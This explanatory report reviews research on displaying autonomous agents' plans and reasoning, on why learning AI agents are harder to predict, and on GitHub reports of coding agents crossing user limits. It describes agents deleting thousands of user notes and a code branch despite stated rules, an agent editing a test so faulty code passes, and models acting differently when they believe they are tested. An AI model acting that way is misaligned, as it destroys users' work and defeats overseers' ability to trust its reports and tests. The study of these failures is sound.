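The technical obstacle was often small. For the MD-11 display, Feary and colleagues had to run an extra wire from the flight management computer to the display electronics, because the two did not normally communicate. The computer had already selected the behaviour, and the wire sent that selection to the display.

NASA's forecast required more calculation, but its designers could write down the autopilot's rules and run them forward from its current settings. They limited it to five minutes because errors in the forecast conditions make longer predictions less accurate. The forecast assumes that the crew will change nothing, so it has to be recalculated whenever a pilot lowers the flaps or selects a new speed.

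The forecast must also start from the aircraft's true state. If a sensor is faulty, as on the Lion Air flight, the program could draw a path that the aircraft will not follow, and the green line would look the same to the pilot as a correct one.

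## Autonomous agents that display their plans, reasons and forecasts, 2014 to 2025

The green line on NASA's display showed where an autopilot would fly if it kept following its fixed rules. By the early 2010s, the US military was funding systems that would choose more of their own actions, such as a robot that picks its own route and a program that plans missions for a group of unmanned vehicles. Jessie Chen, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, and her colleagues expected supervisors to have trouble understanding what these agents were doing and why.

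In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed a model of the information an agent's display should give its supervisor. They based its three levels on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The examples below come from a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers.

| Level | What the display shows | Supervisor's question | Example |
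|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and plans | What is it doing? | The robot's location, resources and current goal |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account | Why is it doing that? | The main reason for its present action, such as saving time |
| 3 | Its predicted outcomes and their uncertainty | What will happen next? | When it expects to arrive and what resources it will use |

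The levels do not match Wiener's questions exactly. The answer to "What will it do next?" is the agent's next planned action, which belongs to level 1. Level 3 covers what the agent expects to follow from that action. A supervisor may need both, for example to know that the robot is about to take a detour and that the detour will make it late.

Level 3 also differs from projection in Endsley's sense, because it displays the agent's forecast rather than the supervisor's own. The two forecasts can reasonably differ. For example, a robot may predict a safe arrival because it lacks a report of an ambush that the supervisor has received. Chen and colleagues hoped that a mismatch between the supervisor's intentions and the predicted outcome would prompt the supervisor to consider other plans. But a supervisor who just adopts the agent's forecast has no separate forecast to compare it with.

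A display can show any of Chen's levels without the others, whereas Endsley's levels build on one another. A supervisor in a hurry, for example, might need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. Chen and colleagues wanted supervisors to accept an agent's advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong, not simply to trust the agent more. A display that showed an agent to be unreliable ought therefore to reduce trust in it.

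### Accepting and rejecting an agent's advice

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the model on college students who directed unmanned vehicles in a simulated base defence. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. In three missions out of eight, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

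Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed the agent's basic plan, the second added its reasoning, and the third added its forecasts and their uncertainty. Students were best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones with the third display. Their trust in the agent also rose, but their workload and response times did not.

The experiment could not separate the effects of showing forecasts and showing uncertainty, because the fullest display added both at once. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes a replication by Stowers and colleagues that separated them. Performance was again best when the display showed everything, including uncertainty, and workload again stayed the same. But this time people took longer to decide as the display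 gave them more to read.

Researchers at the University of Western Australia used a similar task in a series of experiments, but their results for wrong advice were less encouraging. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two of these experiments, in which students chose between two vehicles for each mission. They had to compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, and allow for conditions on the route such as rain. A program called the Recommender suggested one of the vehicles and was right 80% of the time.

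The basic display showed how much weight the Recommender gave to each of the three measures. The fuller display added bar graphs of its calculation, with a symbol for each condition it had included and the number it had added or subtracted for that condition. A student could catch a mistake by comparing the graph with the map. For example, the rain symbol was missing if the Recommender had left out the rain, and the number was wrong if it had got the rain's effect wrong.

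In the first experiment, 73 students accepted 88% of the correct advice with the basic display and 92% with the fuller one. They rejected slightly less of the wrong advice with the fuller display, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, 88 students also accepted more of the correct advice with the fuller display and made decisions faster, but their rejection rate for wrong advice did not change.

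Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of their group's experiments. On average, the fuller display led people to accept more correct advice, decide faster, report less workload and trust the Recommender more. It did not lead them to reject more wrong advice.

The researchers measured the students' decisions with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong from a general tendency to agree. Let H be the share of correct advice that a person accepts and F the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. With z converting each share to a position on the normal curve, the standard measures are

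d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means people are better at telling right advice from wrong, and a lower c means they are more inclined to agree. If H rises and F stays the same, d′ goes up and c goes down, and the pooled results show both changes. The fuller display made people more accurate overall, but only because they accepted more good advice. The stronger tendency to agree follows from the same change, so it is not separate evidence that the display led people to accept errors.

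For a supervisor, though, the missions where the agent is wrong matter most. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024) found the same imbalance. More transparency raised acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 94% but had no overall effect on rejection of wrong advice. With the most transparent display, people using a more reliable Recommender caught a smaller share of its errors than people using a less reliable one.

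That may help explain why Mercado's students did better at rejecting bad plans. Their agent was wrong in three out of eight missions, so they had more reason to check it than students whose Recommender was wrong in one out of five. The errors were also different. Mercado's students had to notice that a plan conflicted with outside information, whereas the Australian students had to find a mistake in a calculation.

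### Measuring whether people can predict the agent

An experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, which Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues also describe, directly measured how well people predicted what an agent would do, rather than how they decided whether to accept its plan. Participants looked for threats in a simulated environment while monitoring the supply robot through its display. Each used four versions of the display, which showed level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, all three levels without uncertainty, and all three with it. The researchers asked them what the robot was doing, why, and what its future state would be.

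People predicted the robot's future state better when the display included its forecasts than when it showed only level 1 or levels 1 and 2. They also understood its reasons better than with levels 1 and 2 alone. Showing uncertainty too brought no further improvement. Workload was the same with every version. Trust was highest with all three levels and no uncertainty shown, though adding uncertainty did not reduce it significantly.

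This is some of the most direct evidence that an agent's display can improve projection. But the display included the robot's expected arrival time and use of resources, so participants could probably answer some questions about the future by reading the answers. That is useful in practice, but it does not show that participants could have predicted the robot's behaviour in a situation its forecast had missed.

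Other results were less favourable. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), which reported an earlier test of the same robot, found no differences in situation awareness or workload between displays. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), a US Army aeromedical report, transparent displays increased workload, and people using opaque displays scored higher on comprehension and projection.

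Few experiments have measured projection. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) screened 1,575 papers for experiments on transparency in safety-critical work and kept 17. Nine measured situation awareness in some form, but only one reported a separate improvement in projection. The two earlier reviews they discuss covered only five experiments each.

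In six of the 17 experiments, people judged an agent's proposals, as in Mercado's. Only one of these six measured situation awareness. With a more transparent display, people answered more questions about the situation correctly but did not rate their own awareness any higher. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that these self-ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness.

The participants are another weakness. Twelve of the 17 studies used people without expertise in the task, mostly students or local residents, and the samples ranged from 10 people to 176. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues later tested more suitable participants in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, asking 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency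 and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and performance but not their workload.

### Too much information

Chen and colleagues warned in 2014 that a more transparent display would give the supervisor more to read and process. However, only two of the studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review found an increase in workload, and several found a decrease. A display can save effort by showing something that the supervisor would otherwise have to work out or remember.

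Extra information can still do harm without making people feel busier. In two experiments by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks. An agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a change of route. Some participants received only the recommendation, while others also received a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead". A third version added the age of the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

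In the first experiment, participants knew little about the new route. Giving them a reason improved their decisions and made them less likely to accept recommendations uncritically. When they were also told the age of the report, they did about as badly as people given no reason. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues think the added detail was ambiguous. An hour-old report of fog might be a reason to doubt the recommendation, but participants had to judge how quickly fog clears. Participants reported more trust in RoboLeader in the two conditions where they performed worse.

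In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons no longer helped. People who described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than others when they received reasons. An explanation may be most useful when it gives supervisors information they cannot easily find elsewhere.

Where the information appears also matters. Skraaning and Jamieson, reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, ran three experiments with licensed nuclear power plant operators. In the first two, control room displays showed automatic activity beside the relevant component, and operators also received messages about what the automation was doing. They responded faster to problems, noticed more deviations and found the task less complex.

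In the third experiment, an agent started up the whole plant from cold, and separate screens showed its past and current activities. The screens did not improve situation awareness or reduce workload. Operators who had them noticed fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch the agent and the plant at the same time, and that the screens drew their attention away from the plant. An interpreter display in a cockpit could carry the same risk.

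One way to address these problems is to let supervisors decide how much to see. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this by giving students a button for the fuller display. They used it on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, and about a fifth of them never used it. In the first experiment, they sensibly chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but their decisions were no more accurate than with either fixed display. A better way is to build the information into the displays people already watch, as the first two nuclear experiments did.

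### Persuasive displays

A clear explanation might also make people trust an agent's advice without checking it. In one study that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, airline pilots acted as ground operators and assessed an automated planner's recommendations for diverting aircraft. They checked the plans less when the planner was more transparent. Less checking saves time when the plans are good, but it also makes a bad plan easier to miss.

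How a display presents a forecast can add to the problem. Chen and colleagues recommended that military displays show the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people take more risks when a decision is framed as a loss. This may prevent some reckless choices. But a 90% chance of success probably also sounds more reassuring than a 10% chance of failure, so it could discourage a supervisor from looking for what might go wrong.

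Mercado's students offer some support for transparency, since they trusted the agent more and still rejected more of its bad plans. Displaying uncertainty should in principle help people decide when to be careful. It seemed to help in Stowers's replication, but it did not improve awareness of the supply robot. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an Australian experiment with a Recommender that was right 75% of the time, found that information about the automation's confidence did not improve accuracy. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) found that feedback meant to help people calibrate their trust did not improve accuracy either.

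How much these displays help may depend partly on the supervisor. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) suggests that people who are better at controlling their attention can make more use of the extra information. If so, a display that works well for one supervisor might do little for another, though an airline or an army could select or train supervisors for attention control.

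### Different tasks, different benefits

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, Bhaskara's review for Australia's defence research organisation, found that the most transparent display did not always give the best results. A review by van de Merwe and colleagues suggests that differences between tasks explain some of this variation.

| What people had to do | Experiments | Main pattern |
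|---|---|---|
| Judge an agent's proposals | 6 | Better decisions, with no increase in workload |
| Supervise an agent and step in when needed | 5 | Moderate benefits, but not in the third nuclear experiment |
| Only watch an agent | 6 | No clear pattern, and little measurement of performance |

The evidence is therefore best for the task in which a supervisor approves an agent's plan before the agent acts. Automation surprises are least likely in this task, because the supervisor already has a good idea of what the agent is about to do. They are more likely when the agent acts first and the supervisor has to keep up, but the experiments on that situation are fewer or less conclusive.

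The effects of transparency vary between tasks, so a good result with one display does not show that revealing more of an agent's reasoning generally makes the agent easier to supervise. This variation is not a reason to abandon transparency, and van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that designers should work out which information a particular task requires.

### Explanations that were true by construction

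These results are difficult to apply to AI agents, mainly because most of the agents in the experiments were scripted or simulated. Mercado's agent was a simulation that the researchers could quickly reconfigure to show different levels of information. In the Australian experiments, the researchers decided which errors the Recommender would make and designed the graphs to match, so when the rain symbol was missing, the Recommender had left the rain out of its calculation.

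This was a sensible way to run the experiments, because it let the researchers study how people use an accurate explanation. But a modern AI agent can generate its own explanation, which may not be true. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, point out that such agents produce fluent reasons that can be hard to trace to evidence. The agents also revise their plans as they work, so a forecast that was accurate when the supervisor read it may soon be out of date.

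Tests of real agents have not yet filled this gap, at least in the military. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They argue that opaque agents that adapt and delegate work weaken an operator's mental model and leave less time to intervene. But they did not assess whether people could supervise such agents, because the practices they reviewed did not include the necessary experiments with human operators.

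The Australian students had an easier task than the supervisor of an AI agent is likely to have, because the Recommender's graphs showed its mistakes accurately. Even so, the students did not reject more of its wrong advice.

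## Whether learning, goal-pursuing systems are harder to predict

An autopilot follows rules that people wrote, even when it surprises its pilots. Pilots usually failed to predict it because nobody had taught them a rule or because the display omitted something the rule depended on. An AI agent usually runs on a language model, a program that learned to produce text from many examples, so nobody wrote its rules. It also chooses its own way of reaching a goal. These differences may make it inherently harder to predict, or supervisors may not yet have the right displays and training.

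A difficulty is incidental if better information or training would remove it. It is intrinsic if it remains for a supervisor who has all the information a human can use. Degani's trouble with his cruise control was incidental, because an indicator light would have reminded him that he had set a speed. A language model's developers have a complete record of its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, but nobody can read those numbers and work out what the model will do. Only a computer can use that information, so having it does not make the difficulty of predicting the model incidental.

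Conventional automation can also be intrinsically hard to predict. Rushby thought that pilots might need a larger mental model to understand some autopilots than anyone could carry. So a property of AI agents makes them inherently harder to predict than conventional automation only if the difficulty it causes is intrinsic and conventional automation has much less of it.

The answer also depends on whether the supervisor wants to predict the agent's next action, the whole sequence of actions, the final result, or how often something will go wrong over many runs. An agent can be hard to predict in one of these respects and easy in another.

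### Endsley's argument

Endsley, who devised the three levels of situation awareness, has argued that learning systems make projection harder. An early version of the argument appears in *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), published by the U.S. Air Force while she was its chief scientist. Designers of a learning system do not have to foresee every situation and specify a response to it, which is a large advantage. But operators may find the system's logic opaque, and even its developers often do not fully understand how it will behave.

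*Autonomous Horizons* also noted that if several copies of a system keep learning in service, each may learn something different, so an operator who knows one copy cannot assume that another will act the same way. Freezing the system after training would keep the copies alike, but a frozen system may cope badly when conditions change.

Endsley (2017) argued in *From Here to Autonomy* that the more autonomous and reliable a system is, the less its operators know about the situation and the less likely they are to be able to take over. She called this the automation conundrum. Her argument is mainly about attention and applies to any automation that works well, including a deterministic autopilot, so it does not show that learning systems are harder to predict. But it does imply that a supervisor will be less ready for a rare surprise from a very capable agent.

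Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) makes the clearest argument that learning itself makes a system harder to predict. A learned system has no distinct rules to study, so users must build their mental model from experience, and they often get it wrong. The system may then change without their noticing. Endsley concludes that people's ability to predict and understand the AI's actions is "severely limited". She cites a finding by Druce and colleagues that people readily adopt very inaccurate mental models of AI systems and are slow to give them up.

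One thorough training course would not solve this. In *Explainable and Transparent AI*, a talk to human factors researchers, Endsley (2019) pointed out that developers may update a learning system monthly, weekly or even daily, so people "can't just train once and be done".

Missing rules and changing behaviour could both plausibly make these systems harder to predict, but they do not establish that the difficulty is intrinsic. Endsley's own remedies include refresher training after each change and displays that show what the system is about to do, which would be pointless if better information could not help. Pilots also often had to learn from experience how their automation behaved.

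Direct evidence was scarce as well. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review for the US military, said that learning systems would probably put considerable strain on people's mental models, and that people may use a system in situations its training did not cover. But it also called for research on how well people understand learning systems compared with static ones, which suggests that nobody had yet measured how much difference learning makes.

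Nobody can derive an AI system's behaviour from a specification, but people often forecast behaviour that they cannot derive, as they do with one another every day. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, does not separate deriving behaviour from forecasting it. He writes that people trust traditional systems because engineers have verified and tested them and know their operating limits. He calls AI systems opaque, empirical and unpredictable because their behaviour emerges from millions of parameters instead of explicit rules.

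### Predicting from goals

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the classic account of how such forecasts work, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. One can trace the electricity through the machine (the physical stance), follow the instructions in its program (the design stance), or treat it as a rational player and work out its best move from its goals and the information it has (the intentional stance).

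Dennett wrote that by 1971 the best chess computers were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, meaning from knowledge of how the programs were designed to work. People had written every instruction in those programs, but having readable rules did not make them predictable in practice. An opponent could still predict a computer's move fairly well by looking for the strongest one.

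*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) sets out the method step by step. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, given its position and purpose, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The method works on people, most mammals and even a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. The predictor does not need to settle whether a chess computer has beliefs as a person does, because the steps are the same either way.

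This suggests that a supervisor may not need to know anything about a model's parameters to predict what an AI agent will do. If a programmer tells an agent to fix a fault that is making a software test fail, the programmer can expect it to read the test, look for the fault, change the code and run the test again. A competent agent should even be easier to predict this way than a poor one, because there are many ways to do a task badly and usually only a few sensible ways to do it.

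Dennett also explained why the end of a process can be easier to predict than the middle. He imagined a Martian who predicts human affairs by charting every physical path, and an Earthling who predicts them from what people believe and want. The Earthling gets the result right without knowing the path. The essay, as quoted on a Lancaster University page, *The intentional stance*, attributes this to patterns in human affairs "absorbing physical perturbations and variations that might as well be considered random". For example, a man who means to be home for dinner will take another road if the first one is closed.

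In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the same idea to chess. He cannot predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, or those of a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". He would guess whatever move looked best to him, so his guesses would be the same for both players. He concludes that believing Kasparov is the better player means expecting the game to end in a position where Kasparov has won, rather than expecting particular moves.

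A reader's comment on *Belief in Intelligence* compares Kasparov with a pinball machine. Knowing the odds at every bounce is enough to work out that the ball will reach the bottom, but knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's choices is not enough to predict that he will win. In principle, the odds of the result could be calculated from the odds of both players' choices in every possible position, but nobody could list them all. Knowing that Kasparov is trying to win is a usable shortcut, and it also explains why he can recover from an unexpected move by his opponent, which a pinball cannot do.

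Randomness need not prevent forecasting either. A supervisor may not know how an agent will carry out its next task but still know that it completed 970 of the last 1,000 similar tasks. If those runs were independent and the next tasks are of the same kind, the agent's success rate is probably between 96% and 98%. Richard and colleagues doubt that testers can support broad claims about how an agent will behave in the field, but they say mature methods could support narrower claims, including claims about measured variation from run to run.

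### Where these forecasts fail

Dennett himself called predictions from the intentional stance "very precarious". They can fail because the predictor is wrong about the system's goals or information, because several moves are equally good, or because the predictor is not skilled enough to find the best one. A design flaw can also produce a move no rational player would make.

Everyone knows that the goal in chess is checkmate, but an agent's goal is less certain. An agent told to fix a failing test could repair the code or change the test so that the faulty code passes. It will repair the code if its goal is to satisfy the programmer, but it may do either if its goal is to make the test pass. The programmer may not know which goal the agent has, even after seeing the instruction.

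When a prediction based on a system's supposed goal fails, people can always explain the failure by attributing a different goal. Dennett observed that in such cases people look for something the system did not know, or reconsider what it wanted, before they question its rationality. This is often reasonable, but a supervisor who finds a new goal to fit each surprise is only explaining behaviour after it happens. The attributed goal is useful only if it also predicts behaviour correctly in new situations.

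The assumption of rationality is less reliable for AI than for a chess champion. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, describe systems that are superhuman at some tasks and fail at others in brittle and often opaque ways. They argue that mental models taken from either deterministic technology or working with people misdescribe these systems. A supervisor who has watched an agent solve a hard problem will naturally expect it to manage an easy one, which is usually a safe inference with a human colleague but less so with these systems. Lou and colleagues add that shared norms and accountability restrain human teammates but do not restrain agents in the same way.

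The chess argument has another weakness as a guide to supervision. The rules of chess exclude every harmful way of winning, so Kasparov's opponent knows that he will not win by secretly removing a rook. In most work, an agent could get the right result by means its supervisor would have forbidden, such as deleting a colleague's files to free up disk space.

Sifakis distinguishes transient goals, which an agent achieves and then sets aside, such as reaching a destination, from invariant goals, which are constraints it has to respect throughout, such as avoiding collisions. An agent's skill at finding a way to its destination is a reason to expect that it will get there, but not that it will respect the constraints. A more resourceful agent will also find more ways of reaching the destination that break them.

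Statistical forecasts work only while future runs resemble the ones they are based on, and they are weak for rare events. If an agent has done nothing harmful in 1,000 independent runs, its supervisor can be 95% confident only that the rate of harm is below about 0.3%. At 10,000 tasks a day, that could still mean up to about 30 harmful actions daily.

Safety-critical systems must be far more reliable than observation alone can practically show. Sifakis gives the standard for such systems as about one failure per 100 million hours of operation. To establish that rate by observation alone, a tester would need about 300 million hours without a failure, or some 34,000 years for one system. Running thousands of copies in parallel would shorten the wait, but every retraining would cast doubt on the hours already recorded. Engineers can make stronger claims about conventional automation because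 they can also examine its rules.

### Paths and outcomes

A small calculation shows how far apart the path and the result can be. Suppose that a supervisor can correctly predict each of an agent's steps with probability p, and that the steps are independent. The supervisor foresees the whole path of n steps with probability

pⁿ

A supervisor who predicts each step with 95% accuracy will get every step right in only about 36% of 20-step paths, assuming errors at different steps are independent (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

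Now suppose that a share r of the runs that depart from the expected path still reach the expected result. The supervisor is then right about the result with probability

pⁿ + (1 − pⁿ)r

If r = 0.9, this comes to 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.9, or about 94%.

| Steps | Whole path foreseen | Expected result reached | Expected result reached by an unforeseen path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 98% | 20% |
| 20 | 36% | 94% | 58% |
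| 50 | 8% | 91% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 90% | 89% |

Longer tasks make the agent's path almost impossible to predict, while the forecast of the result never falls below 90%. Both sides of the argument can therefore be right about the same agent, because Endsley's supervisor cannot predict with much confidence what it will do several steps ahead, even though Yudkowsky's spectator can predict the result.

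The last column shows that in a 20-step task, 58% of all runs produce the expected result in a way the supervisor did not expect. Most of these differences will be harmless, such as opening two files in a different order. But if one in 50 of these runs involved something the supervisor would have forbidden, a little over 1% of all runs would do harm and still look successful to anyone who checked only the result.

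The figures of 95% and nine in ten are only illustrative, and the supervisor's accuracy depends heavily on the second. If only half of the departures recovered, the supervisor would be right about the result of a 20-step task 68% of the time. The recovery rate, r, will be high for a skilled agent that notices its mistakes and low for one that builds on them.

Treating steps as independent is also a simplification. Richard and colleagues point out that variation behaves differently along a chain of steps than in a single output, because each output becomes the next step's input. If the unexpected steps cluster in a few runs, a supervisor with the same average accuracy will predict more runs in full. At the extreme, if every wrong prediction fell in the same 5% of runs, the supervisor would predict the other 95% in full.

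A supervisor can also do better by forecasting a few steps at a time. A supervisor who predicts each step with 95% accuracy gets all of the next five right 77% of the time, and can then forecast again from wherever the agent is. NASA's cockpit forecast relied on the same approach. This works for an agent only if the agent acts slowly enough to follow or stops at intervals.

The calculation also applies to pilots and autopilots, since a pilot with a gap in his mental model has a p below 1. But a pilot who learned the missing rule and could see the relevant settings would predict the autopilot's response to a given input every time. Whether AI agents are different depends on how close to 1 better information could bring p, which varies from one property to another.

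### Rules, chance and wording

People who think AI agents are harder to predict usually point to one or more of seven properties, each of which affects comprehension and projection differently.

| Property | Effect on comprehension | Effect on projection |
|---|---|---|
| No readable rules or list of modes | The supervisor cannot look up why the agent acted | Forecasts have to come from past behaviour or presumed goals |
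| Random sampling of outputs | An action may have no reason beyond chance | The same task can go differently next time |
| Sensitivity to wording and context | A trivial detail may have caused the action | A small change can spoil a good forecast |
| Changed behaviour after retraining | Old explanations may no longer hold | Past behaviour becomes a weaker guide |
| Memory that accumulates in use | The cause may lie weeks in the past | Two copies may respond differently to the same instruction |
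| Freedom to choose means | A step may make sense only as part of a plan | The result may be easier to foresee than the path |
| Beliefs about the supervisor | The reason may include what the agent thinks the supervisor wants | Behaviour under observation may not carry over |

MD-11 pilots also had to manage without many of the rules, but the manufacturer could have printed them, whereas no complete list exists for a language model. Researchers can extract approximate rules from a neural network, as Endsley and a colleague did in 1997, but the U.S. Air Force warned that such rules may miss some of the system's behaviour. In familiar situations, experience can make up for much of this, just as a dog's owner predicts the dog well without a manual. In situations unlike any that people have seen, learning systems are inherently much harder to predict than conventional automation.

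But the language model is only part of an agent. Richard and colleagues distinguish it from the surrounding software, which supplies its memory and tools and runs it step after step. Programmers wrote that software in the ordinary way. If it gives the agent no way to make a payment, a supervisor can predict that the agent will not make one directly, however opaque the model is. Such limits rule out some actions, but they do not determine which of the remaining ones the agent will take.

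Language models produce text by random sampling. The model gives each possible next fragment a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Autopilots don't normally do this, though wind and faulty sensors bring some chance into their behaviour. No one can predict the pick, however much they know, so the difficulty is intrinsic for a single run. Over many runs it is incidental, because testing can measure how often each kind of behaviour occurs. Developers can also remove most of the variation by making the software always pick the most probable fragment.

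Randomness is a serious problem mainly when it affects a large decision. A random choice between two equally good words does not make an agent harder to supervise, but a random choice early on can lead the agent to a different plan, which then shapes every later step.

Sensitivity to wording and context would remain even if developers removed all randomness. Conventional automation is also sensitive to context to some extent. The same turn of a vertical speed wheel can have opposite effects before and during a level-off. But that difference depends on a few variables that a designer can list, and even a Boeing 747-400 has only a few hundred combinations of modes. An instruction with 30 places where the writer could choose between two phrasings has more than a billion possible versions, and the documents that come with it add more variation.

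Testers can try a sample of versions rather than all of them. According to Richard and colleagues, established methods require only that the space of possible behaviour be bounded clearly enough for the sample to represent the whole. Agents make this condition harder to meet because they choose their own sources as they work. A supervisor may write the instruction carefully and still not know what the agent will read on the fifth web page it opens. Testing with varied wording can reduce the difficulty, and a model that responds consistently to rephrasing has less of it to begin with, so part of it is incidental. The rest is intrinsic because the response to untested text remains uncertain.

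### Retraining and memory

Retraining is less of an intrinsic difficulty than Endsley's argument might suggest. The 737 pilots whose airline flew several versions of the software had the same trouble on a smaller scale. Many language models also keep the same parameters between releases, so they do not change continuously in the way the U.S. Air Force feared. A supervisor who knows when a new version arrives can treat earlier experience with caution, and an organisation can test the new version before using it.

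Retraining does bring back the problem of missing rules. A manufacturer that changes one rule in an autopilot can tell pilots which one, even if the change has side effects elsewhere, as Rushby found. A developer who retrains a model can describe what the training was for but cannot list everything it altered. Lou and colleagues also note that changes may come from new safety policies, revised standing instructions or wider access to tools, and that users may be unaware of them. Developers could at least announce these changes, so not knowing that a system has changed is an incidental difficulty. Predicting the full effects of a change is an intrinsic difficulty until people have gained experience with the new version.

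Memory is the property that conventional automation most clearly shares with AI agents. Degani's cruise control and the 737 that missed its descent both acted on stored values that their users had overlooked, and displaying those values would have solved the problem. An AI agent's memory can hold far more and affects more of what the agent does. Richard and colleagues argue that an agent that retains information is no longer the system testers examined, even if nobody has announced a change.

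How much a supervisor can do about this depends on the form of the memory. Richard and colleagues list several forms, including plain text and databases that store information as lists of numbers. A supervisor can read a short text file and may notice that the agent has recorded a mistaken preference, but nobody can read lists of numbers that way. A very long text is hardly better, since a person would not have time to read it or know which line will matter next. The difficulty is mostly incidental for an agent with a small, readable memory and becomes more intrinsic as the memory grows.

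### Means and beliefs

AI agents differ from autopilots most in their freedom to choose how to pursue a goal. A flight management system picks its altitude and speed targets from fixed lists, and Lou and colleagues note that older planning programs worked with a set of actions that someone could list. An AI agent can write a new program, delegate part of the job or change its plan halfway through. Lou and colleagues conclude that nobody can be fully certain what it will do until it has finished.

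When an agent is more skilled than its supervisor, at least part of the difficulty of predicting it is unavoidable. A supervisor who could always foresee Kasparov's next move could play as well as Kasparov. People use a highly capable agent because it finds solutions they would not have found, so they cannot also know every step in advance. This limit does not apply to routine work. An accountant who asks an agent to reconcile invoices can anticipate most of the steps because she could do the job herself, only more slowly.

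The same freedom makes the result easier to foresee, because an agent with several routes can recover when one fails. It therefore makes the agent easier to predict when the supervisor cares only about a result that is easy to check, but harder to predict when the means matter. An agent could reduce this difficulty by stating its plan beforehand and then keeping to it.

An agent's beliefs about its supervisor make prediction difficult in a different way. Dennett anticipated this in the chess example, where the computer's best move might depend on whether it had information about his weaknesses as a player. Lou and colleagues describe agents that infer what their human collaborators intend and anticipate how they will respond. The supervisor of such an agent has to predict behaviour that depends partly on the agent's prediction of the supervisor.

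Much of an agent's adaptation to its supervisor is harmless and even helpful. An agent that has learned that its supervisor dislikes long reports will write short ones, which is unlikely to surprise the supervisor. The problem is more serious if the agent behaves differently when it believes that someone is watching or testing it. Conventional automation almost never does this unless it is programmed to, as Volkswagen's software was when it recognised emissions tests. Investigators could find that rule in the code, but a language model may have learned a similar distinction without anyone intending it.

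This difficulty would be incidental if people could reliably read what an agent believes about its situation, because they could then make separate forecasts for when it believes it is being tested and when it believes it is at work. Without that ability, the difficulty is intrinsic, and it also undermines the statistical forecasts that help with several of the other properties. A supervisor can learn more about an agent with random outputs by running it more often. But if an agent can recognise a test, a thousand more test runs would improve forecasts of its behaviour in tests and might not improve forecasts of its behaviour at work.

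## What surprises people who supervise AI agents

Software developers now supervise AI agents that edit files, run commands and publish code for them. When an agent surprises them, they often report it on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss faults. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) used these reports to study what happens when an agent crosses a limit that its user thought was in force.

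Yan searched for reports about Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The main search returned 1,161 reports, and a script ranked them by how clearly they described an expectation, a consequential action and an attempt to step in. Yan screened 106 reports and reconstructed 30 episodes. For each episode, Yan compared the limit the user relied on with what the software enforced.

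| What went wrong | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered | 17 | Safety rules in a subfolder loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool |
| The user treated a written instruction as an enforced rule | 5 | A user asked to see old files before the agent deleted them, and it deleted thousands of current notes |
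| The user did not know the agent or tool could do something | 5 | A user's sign-in email address ended up in the records of code changes |
| The user understood an enforced control correctly, but it failed | 3 | Gemini CLI listed 14 rules against dangerous commands as active, and the agent still deleted a branch of the code twice |

In the subfolder case, Claude Code's automatic mode told the agent to prefer shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) for reading and writing files. The safety rules did not load for those commands. One of the agent's edits put an invisible character into a file, and the damage had reached the backups by the time the user noticed it days later.

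Yan concludes that making existing controls more reliable would not have prevented most of these failures, because the users mainly needed to see what each control covered. But the classification depends on one researcher's coding, which nobody else checked, and some users would say that a safety rule that does not load is simply broken.

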